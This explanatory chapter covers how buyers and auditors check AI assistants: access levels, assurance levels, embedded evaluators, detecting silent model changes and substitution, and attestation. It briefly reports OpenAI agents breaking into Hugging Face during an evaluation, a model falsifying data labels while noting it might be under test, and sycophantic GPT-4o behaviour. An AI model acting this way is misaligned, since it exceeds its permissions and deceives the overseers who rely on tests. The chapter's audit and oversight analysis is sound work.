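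White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any wording in a contract could make the assistant send the file to a stranger. With black-box access, the auditor has to try one wording after another. With the model's parameters, the auditor can calculate how small changes to the text would affect the probability of the harmful action, keep the changes that raise it, and repeat. If this search fails, the result is stronger evidence of safety than a failed search by trial and error, though it isn't proof. The auditor can also train a copy of the model further to bring out dormant abilities, and check the model's activations for signs that it has recognised the test.

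Auditors with outside-the-box access can learn how the developer built the system and how the vendor runs it. If they have the training data, they can check whether it contained the test questions. If they have the internal test results, they can find out whether the company published only the good ones. They can also use this information to choose their own tests. For example, if an incident report describes two emails that went to the wrong person, they can start by testing for that error.

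Vendors reasonably worry that deeper access will lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors run their tools on a model without being able to download it. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a "clean team" can read confidential papers but stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict. They also describe how Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested secure hardware intended to protect the company's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the company. So far, such trials have covered only small systems that are not in commercial use.

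In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, rejects all five of the paper's points as objections to her work. She says she doesn't have to guess at unusual inputs, because she gets as much historical data as she can and studies how a system treated real people. She argues that an auditor should decide whether something is going wrong and leave finding the faulty component to the people who repair it. An auditor who also did repairs would have an incentive to find problems that suit the repair business. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she does not care how it reasons. She considers explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense" and says that even the programmers don't really understand them.

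O'Neil is right about many questions. If a company wants to know whether its assistant omits more clauses from Polish contracts than from English ones, a large sample of real summaries will answer the question, and inspecting the model's parameters would add little. Records of ordinary work also largely avoid the problem of models behaving differently in tests.

However, a vendor's full historical records give an auditor more than black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, so someone with only a prompt box can't do what O'Neil does. Her method also works best when the future resembles the past, as it often does for software that repeatedly makes one narrow decision. An assistant with access to a mailbox can do many more things, and an attacker may need only one input that isn't in the records. Casper and colleagues have the better argument about what a system could do under attack,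 and about anything that never shows up in its outputs.

| Question | Access that can answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Does the assistant omit more clauses from Polish contracts than from English ones? | Black-box tests or, better, records of real use |
| Could a determined attacker make it send a file to a stranger? | White-box access to search for attacks, and the complete product to confirm that they work |
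| Which layer lost clause 14? | Separate access to the model, the filters and the vendor's logs |
| Did the training data contain the test questions? | The training data |
| Has anyone at the vendor read the contract? | Access records and the staff who keep them |

Records are hard to interpret without the people who produced them. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. A log might show that an account called "review-2" opened the supply contract three times. An engineer could say in a minute whether the account belongs to a filter or a person, which an outsider might need days to find out. Staff can be mistaken or loyal to their employer, so auditors still have to check what they are told against the records.

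Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs expertise matching every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understand. Few organisations could meet that standard alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists, for example in security or biology, and take responsibility for the combined result.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

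An audit's access, time and scope determine how much confidence it can support. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that level of confidence clear to readers.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they still assume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company tells them is true |
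| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some access to model internals; samples of logs and training data; incident records; staff from several departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results; practice that departs from policy | Their samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
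| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Nobody is using a completely new method of evasion |

An AAL-1 audit also supports conclusions about only one system, while an AAL-3 audit can examine anything the company does. Auditors at AAL-1 have black-box access, but it is better than a customer's because they can read the model's chain of thought and switch off some of its filters. Even so, the paper concedes that some other fields would not count this level as an audit by their standards.

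Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading developers, such as those that, in the past year, have produced a system within three months of the best. They do not say who should use AAL-3 or AAL-4, the top two levels. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. One use they have in mind for AAL-4 is checking an agreement between the United States and China, which requires far more assurance than a buyer of contract summaries needs.

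The paper estimates, with what it calls very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A small vendor is unlikely to spend that much, so many commercial "audits" will probably fall below AAL-1. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, and those organisations would benefit if companies adopted the scale. The paper is still useful to a sceptical reader because it lists what auditors would miss at every level.

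Even tests of leading models can fall short of AAL-1. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and could see its chain of thought on two of those days. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Given this awareness and the short time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. A vendor's sales page could quote the 0.17% without this conclusion, which is a good reason to read the evaluator's own report.

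### METR's investigation at OpenAI

An August 2026 investigation at OpenAI by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how much the terms of access matter. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study what the agents had done.

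The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised problems with the data. They had far more access than any customer could get. They could question staff, and they received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

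The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI defined the period they could study. According to Redwood researcher Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. A customer could not learn from METR's report whether the agents had reached customers' files.

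The investigators also faced practical limits. The transcripts were so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. For this they mostly used a model that had played a small part in the attack. They could not query the model responsible for most of the activity, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. It could describe the scope and terms of the work in general. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The report states at the start that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers have to take METR's word for that, but they are much better off than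 if METR had not mentioned redactions at all.

METR also discloses that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows that an evaluator can feel pressure from a company that pays it nothing. OpenAI also deserves some credit for bringing in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way. In October, METR reported that reviewers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

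### Evaluators who work inside the company

The Hugging Face incident in July strengthened the case for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company for weeks or months. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally before releasing them. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can assess those by testing the model alone. Apollo had an interest in the outcome because it was preparing to do embedded evaluations, but the argument is sound regardless.

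Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September 2026 that AI companies embed outside evaluators. He wrote that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised "employee level" access.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the leaders of several evaluation groups, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to be independent of the companies and to have full editorial control. They also ask companies to embed several organisations and let them report disagreements. Finally, they ask companies to let evaluators publish their methods and evidence, protect them from retaliation, and give them the same access as highly privileged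 employees. The letter makes an exception for customers' sensitive data, which would keep evaluators from reading the supply contract but could also make it harder for them to check how staff handle such files.

Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who work inside a company get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Friday nights, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

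Capture is a serious risk, but evaluators kept outside a company would be unable to see much of what they need to judge. It seems better to let them in and limit how long any one person stays. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. The letter's call for several organisations should also help, since evaluators who have grown fond of the company may be more careful if another team could contradict them. Companies and readers should also not treat an evaluator's presence at OpenAI as a finding, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

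### Who could change the report

Amodei said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Amodei also reserved Anthropic's right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not merely unfavourable findings. Chiodo thought a company that opened with such a reservation had "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected redactions to be more a political and commercial matter than a technical one.

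The negotiations soon tested those promises. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. This concern is reasonable, because an evaluator who has seen how one leading laboratory trains its models can't forget it while working at another. One proposal would have barred evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Another would have had employees watch the evaluators work, which could discourage other staff from speaking frankly to the evaluators.

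A rule that protects only genuine trade secrets would not end the dispute. Another person told Reuters that the information a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, if a training method makes a model more capable and more likely to hide its reasoning, a report would have to describe the method to explain the danger.

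OpenAI reached agreements with several evaluators in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its pilot, a six-week review, starting in December, of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. The table compares these terms with the letter's conditions.

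| | The evaluators' letter | Transluce's pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Equivalent to that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides whether to grant more |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process for specified interests | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
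| Internal models | No general exclusion | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Unredacted findings go to a board safety committee, which can also hear complaints |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction, because outsiders need embedded evaluators most for those models. An internal model was also the main model involved in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's board committee will receive the results, but customers won't. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

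Transluce can tell the public whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it plans to report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency", for the six people it is sending to OpenAI for four months. Readers who know that something is missing from a redacted report can lower their confidence in it. When a report omits the terms of the audit, readers can sometimes find them elsewhere. For example, OpenAI has published information about the confidentiality and publication terms it agrees with outside testers.

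NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the programme appeared to give much more restricted access than Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but says they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. That is a fair judgement of a first attempt. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

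### Who pays, and who chooses the auditor

An auditor paid by the vendor has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. From AAL-3 upwards, they think someone other than the audited company should pay. Vendor-paid reports, including SOC 2 reports, can still be valuable, but a buyer should ask how much of the auditor's income comes from the vendor and whether the auditor also advised on the controls it examined. Desai, whose own firm sells AI assessments, gives advising on those controls as an example of when readers should question an auditor's objectivity.

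Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent, because the company still decides whether to invite it back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, does not address companies that use future access to pressure evaluators. The paper also says that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who receives a generous job offer from the company during the evaluation.

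Gaps in a standard don't prove that any evaluator has softened a report, and Bak-Coleman goes too far in treating the evaluations as clearly captured. But METR's account of its own drafting shows that the concern about future access is realistic. A buyer can ask an evaluator about what AEF-1 leaves out, starting with whether anyone on the team has recently worked for the vendor or is discussing a job there.

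Outside audits became a political commitment on 29 September 2026, when the White House released an accord calling on AI companies to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators, with an independent board committee overseeing the findings. The accord gave no dates, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the administration and the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on deadlines in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

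These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Desai points out that the accord also doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm for a two-week review of a single product, another could give several teams a year inside the company, and both could say they had complied. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. He finds this plausible, even though the pilots fall short of what Altman had promised two weeks before the accord.

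A vendor may tell a buyer in January that it has an external auditor under the White House accord. The buyer then knows only that the vendor has hired someone. The buyer should ask for the auditor's name, the scope of the work and the due date of the first report, and leave the "evidence" column of the claims table empty until that report arrives.

### Models withheld from the UK AI Security Institute

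A government institute may depend on AI companies for access to their models, even though it does not depend on them for income. The UK AI Security Institute has typically tested leading models before their release. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. The decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced systems.

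On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute reportedly did not get access to these models either. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), an article on the technology site ITPro, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company replied to ITPro before publication, so the explanation for the September releases comes from the US government, not the companies.

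The institute regained access and tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. But the episode shows that even a well-funded public tester can lose access at short notice, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the model. The lack of British results for Opus 5.5 is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had something to hide. It still leaves buyers with one fewer independent source, and American officials' tests will replace it only if someone publishes the results.

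## Checking that the assistant in use is the one that was assessed

Audits and buyers' own tests describe an assistant only as it was when it was examined. If the company approves Calder Assistant 3.2 in January, employees may still see that name on the screen in March after Calder has changed almost everything else about the assistant.

Calder could have moved to a newer release of Orrin 5, edited the system prompt, loosened a filter or given the email tool a new function. Its router could be sending long contracts to a cheaper model. Orrin Labs could have quantized the model, which means storing its parameters less precisely, to save money. A server fault could also be spoiling some of the answers without anyone having decided to change anything. Many changes are improvements, and a vendor that has just learned of a new jailbreak has a good reason to adjust its filters without warning anyone.

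### Silent changes that vendors later explained

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late that Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Anyone who used GPT-4o throughout that week used three different configurations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had not announced the update because it expected a fairly subtle change. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024, all under the same name.

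OpenAI's tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. A customer's test could easily have the same gap. A test set of only contract summaries might have given the flattering version a normal score, so it's worth adding a few tasks in which an employee confidently misreads a clause and the assistant should object.

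A company can change an assistant's behaviour without retraining it, by editing its system prompt. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes the company's statement that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the change bypassed xAI's review process, and the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. xAI promised stricter reviews, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders can then see edits to the published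 prompts, but they still have to trust that xAI runs the text it publishes.

In 2025, Anthropic accidentally degraded some of Claude's responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how, from 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. A user who reached a wrong server tended to stay on it, while a colleague might notice nothing. Two more bugs appeared in late August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and that the bugs alone were to blame.

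Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Customers with confidential contracts want those controls, so they have to accept that a vendor may take longer to find some faults.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced weeks of complaints about its coding assistant to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting too long for answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users complained and Anthropic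 reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, as Willison (2026) noted. On 16 April, it added an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt the quality of the code, and withdrew it four days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) confirms that the model's parameters did not change during this period.

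### Fixing the version

Developers that sell access through an API, an interface for other software, often offer dated model versions. A customer can "pin" one of these versions, which means they keep getting it until the developer withdraws it. Chat apps seldom offer this choice. Calder's customers therefore rely on Calder to pin Orrin 5, and they can ask whether it has.

Pinning prevents the most obvious kind of change, but it wouldn't have helped Claude Code's users, since their model never changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that although a pinned name implies a consistent model, providers may still replace the software and hardware that run it, or modify the model itself in response to new jailbreaks. Another drawback is that a customer who stays on an old release may miss its successor's better defences against planted instructions. Pinning is therefore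 most sensible as a way to gain time to test the next release before switching.

People affected by a model change can miss it even when the provider announces it publicly. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It recorded this in its public changelog, but a customer's software could keep requesting the old name and receive the new model's answers.

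### Rerunning a private test

The company needs a way to notice unannounced changes. It can keep a set of test tasks, with the expected answers and the original settings, and rerun them on a schedule and after every announced update. It should keep the tasks private, both to keep them out of training data and because a dishonest vendor that recognised them could send them to a better model than it uses for other requests.

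Suppose the assistant passed 95% of its tasks in January and passes 90% in March. Whether this is a real decline or bad luck depends on the number of trials. With *n* independent trials on each occasion, pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and an average pass rate *p̄*, the usual test statistic is

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*]

The denominator is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. Here *p̄* is 0.925, so with 400 trials the denominator is about 0.0186 and *z* is about 2.7. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. With 100 trials the denominator doubles and *z* falls to about 1.3, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 18% of the time.

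| Trials on each occasion | *z* for a fall from 95% to 90% | Chance of detecting a true decline of this size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.3 | 27% |
| 200 | 1.9 | 48% |
| 400 | 2.7 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 99% |

The last column uses the conventional threshold of 1.96. A company that runs 100 trials would miss a real five-point decline almost three times in four, so a small test that finds no significant decline is only weak evidence that there was none.

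Using the same 400 contracts both times makes a change easier to detect, because some contracts are hard for any version. Suppose 24 contracts that passed in January fail in March, and 4 that failed in January pass. The other 372 provide no evidence of change. If the assistant had not changed, the 28 that switched should split about evenly, and a split of 24 to 4 gives a *z* of (24 − 4)/√28, or about 3.8. The pass rate still falls from 95% to 90%, but the evidence for the fall is stronger.

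A company that tests weekly at the 1.96 threshold should expect two or three false alarms a year even if the assistant never changes. It can avoid most of them by repeating the test on fresh contracts before raising the alarm.

A pass rate also changes little when a fault affects few requests. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of requests, a normal pass rate of 95% would have fallen only to about 94.2%, even if every misrouted answer had failed. A monthly test can also miss brief changes, and would probably have missed OpenAI's flattering update, which lasted less than a week. The checks on real work already made by the company using the assistant would have had a better chance of catching it.

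### When the results shift

The company should first rule out changes on its own side, such as a new permission or a different reasoning setting. It can then check the vendor's release notes and status page. A status page may lag well behind the problem. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records progress on the faulty servers on 12 September, after users had been complaining for more than a month.

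If the same model is available through an API, the company can rerun the failed tasks there to help locate the fault. During the Claude Code problems the API worked normally, so worse results in the product alone would have pointed to the software around the model. The company can then send the vendor dated examples. Until it gets an explanation, it can go back to approving every email by hand, which takes some staff time but doesn't depend on the diagnosis being right.

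### Statistical tests of which model is answering

Companies that host or resell models can profit by charging for an expensive model and secretly answering with a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", which are unofficial services that provide access to well-known models, and found that one provider's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave measurably different answers from the official versions.

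Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, told several models in their system prompts that they were Meta's Llama, and the models usually answered that they were. Without such an instruction, the models could name their family and developer but rarely their size or whether they were compressed.

An early statistical test came from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. They collected about ten continuations for each of 25 passages from Wikipedia, once from a trusted copy of a model and once from the service under test. They compared the continuations position by position. If *M* is the average number of positions at which two continuations match, the test statistic is

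*D* = *M*(trusted, trusted) + *M*(service, service) − 2*M*(trusted, service)

When the two sources are the same, continuations match across them as often as within each, and *D* is close to zero. To work out how large *D* could get by chance, the researchers compared pairs of samples that both came from the trusted copy. In simulations, the test detected a typical modification about three times in four (median power 77.4%). In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (services offering a particular model), and 11 differed from the model Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference does not necessarily mean that the company was cheating or that its version was worse, because compressing the model or handling a setting differently can also change the distribution of answers.

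Cai and colleagues showed how a provider could evade such a test. When they replaced only 20% of a model's answers with ones from a compressed version, the test detected the substitution no better than chance. They also trained programs to tell compressed models from the originals by their writing, but these were right about half the time, the same as guessing.

It is especially hard to detect a host that uses a different model for only some of its answers, because honest hosts also differ in their randomness settings, hidden instructions and penalties for repetition. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusted Gao's test and a later one to tolerate these differences. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test detected a host that used a different model for 10% of its answers.

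Their own method runs a copy of the claimed model and measures how much each answer would surprise it. A token is a word or part of a word, and its surprisal *s* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If *H* is the surprisal that the model would expect at that point and *σ*² its variance, the score for the whole answer is

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²)

An answer from the claimed model should score near zero. Another model's answer may contain words that are very unlikely under the claimed model, which raises the score. The researchers choose the randomness setting that brings the batch's average score closest to zero. This corrects for most legitimate differences between hosts. They then count the answers that still score above 3 and flag the host if there are more than a legitimate configuration would produce.

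In tests on 26 honest endpoints, the method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. With 200 requests, 10% of them answered by a substitute model, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. However, the method almost always missed one deployment of the claimed model's immediate predecessor when the answers were long, even when the predecessor supplied a quarter of them. It also raised an alarm in at least 79% of audits of a host that openly added its own system prompt. Outsiders can't use the method on Claude or GPT because it needs the model's parameters.

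For closed models, *KBF* (2026) uses the developer's official API as the reference. Its questions are near the limit of what the model can answer, because most models answer questions about common facts correctly and even the genuine model answers very obscure ones inconsistently. The method detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms on 16 controls. This is strong evidence that it can catch a dishonest reseller, but it doesn't address changes by the developer, which would also change the reference.

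The difference between identifying a model and detecting changes to it matters for most buyers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that methods for telling models apart tend to average out variation within a model, while a provider may alter its service and still regard it as the same model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for any change by comparing a service with how it behaved earlier.

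One test for changes to a model uses prompts for which two words are almost tied as the model's first choice. If the two words' internal scores differ by *g*, the higher-scoring word is e^(*g*/*T*) times as likely as the other, where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. With an exact tie, each word appears half the time. If an update creates a difference of just 0.01, the words remain almost equally likely at a temperature of 1, but at 0.001 one becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, which then almost never appears.

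To find these prompts, the researchers send short random inputs three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They sample each of five such prompts 50 times as a baseline, then three times at each check. If the model is unchanged and two words are equally likely, its three answers to one prompt would all match a quarter of the time, but this would happen on all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, they found eight lasting changes, including Together's redirection. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

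Such an alarm can't distinguish an improvement from a fault, and a change of hardware may set it off. About a fifth of the endpoints searched yielded no suitable prompts. The method also needs an API with an adjustable temperature, which an employee using Calder's app doesn't have. Calder could run it on Orrin Labs's API, though, and repeat the slower tests of summary quality after each alarm.

### Remote attestation

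A vendor that cooperates can offer much better evidence. With remote attestation, a server's hardware produces a signed statement of which software it is running, and the customer's device checks the statement before sending anything. A typical system works like this:

1. The vendor builds a software image, the complete package that the server will run, and computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the package. It enters the hash in a public log that allows additions but not undetected deletions or edits.
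2. When the server starts, its hardware measures the software by computing hashes of what it loads.
3. The customer's device sends the server a random number. The chip signs the number and the measurements with a protected key that the device can trace to the chip's manufacturer. The random number prevents the vendor from replaying an old statement.
4. The device checks the signature and looks for the measurements in the log. If they aren't there, it refuses to send the request.
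5. If they are, the device encrypts the request so that only the attested server can read it.

The best-known example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the servers' software images so that researchers can inspect them, and its devices send requests only to servers running listed software. In 2025, Meta announced a related system, Private Processing for WhatsApp, and Google announced another, Private AI Compute.

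The public log is important because a signature alone isn't enough. A phone can use the signature to confirm that the server runs a particular image, but not to check whether that image secretly copies every contract to the vendor. With the log, the vendor can't give one customer a special version without leaving a trace, and researchers can examine the version that everyone gets. Someone has to do that examination, though, and the vendor has to publish enough to make it possible.

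To cover the model itself, the measurements must include a hash of its parameters. If the auditor recorded this hash during the audit, customers could later tell whether the model had changed without seeing the parameters. Cai and colleagues consider this kind of hardware the strongest available defence against substitution, and found that it has little effect on performance. On one Nvidia H100 chip running a small Llama model, the protection reduced total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, though by about 15% with one. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 20% for the same type of chip. It adds that widespread adoption would require expensive changes to existing systems, many of which use other chips. Anthropic, for instance, serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google.

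If the hardware is sound, attestation proves which software ran, but not that the software or the model is safe. An attested server could have run OpenAI's flattering update or Anthropic's faulty code from August 2025 and produced a valid signature each time. If the system prompt arrives as ordinary data rather than as part of the measured image, an edit like the one at xAI would leave the measurements unchanged. Attesting the server that runs Orrin 5 also doesn't verify what runs on Calder's own servers, which handle the contract before and after the model does.

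The customer must also trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical protection around the server. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors by tapping the connection to their memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a vendor with its own data centre has. Attestation therefore protects better against a careless vendor, a rogue engineer or a remote intruder than against a vendor determined to cheat.

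### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust a chip. The vendor publishes a commitment to its model, a code that ties the vendor to specific parameters without revealing them. With each answer, the vendor supplies a mathematical proof that this model produced the answer from this input. Anyone can check the proof without learning the parameters, whose secrecy is the vendor's main competitive concern.

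The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proofs. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to produce a proof for one prediction by a small image-recognition model. Guo and colleagues report that newer systems for language models remain impractical for commercial services, partly because they restrict the model to whole-number arithmetic, which runs inefficiently on modern AI chips.

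Their own proposal is to require proof for only a small random sample of answers. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for proof after receiving the answers. Suppose the vendor cheats on 10% of requests and a check on one of those requests detects the cheating only 1% of the time. On average, one check in 1,000 would then expose the vendor, so about 3,000 checks would give a 95% chance of catching it. The arithmetic is the same as for the limit on failures after a clean test. A large service handles far more requests than that, so the proofs add little work per request on average. In their experiments, keeping the necessary records reduced a server's output by 1% or less.

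Each check was 400 to 900 times slower than producing the answer normally. The prototype ran its checks inside a protected Intel processor, a form of trusted hardware, so a purely cryptographic check would be even slower. The scheme assumes that the vendor can't recognise the auditor and cheats only to save money. It would catch a vendor that economised on every tenth contract, but its guarantees don't cover one that spent extra to tamper with a single customer's answers.

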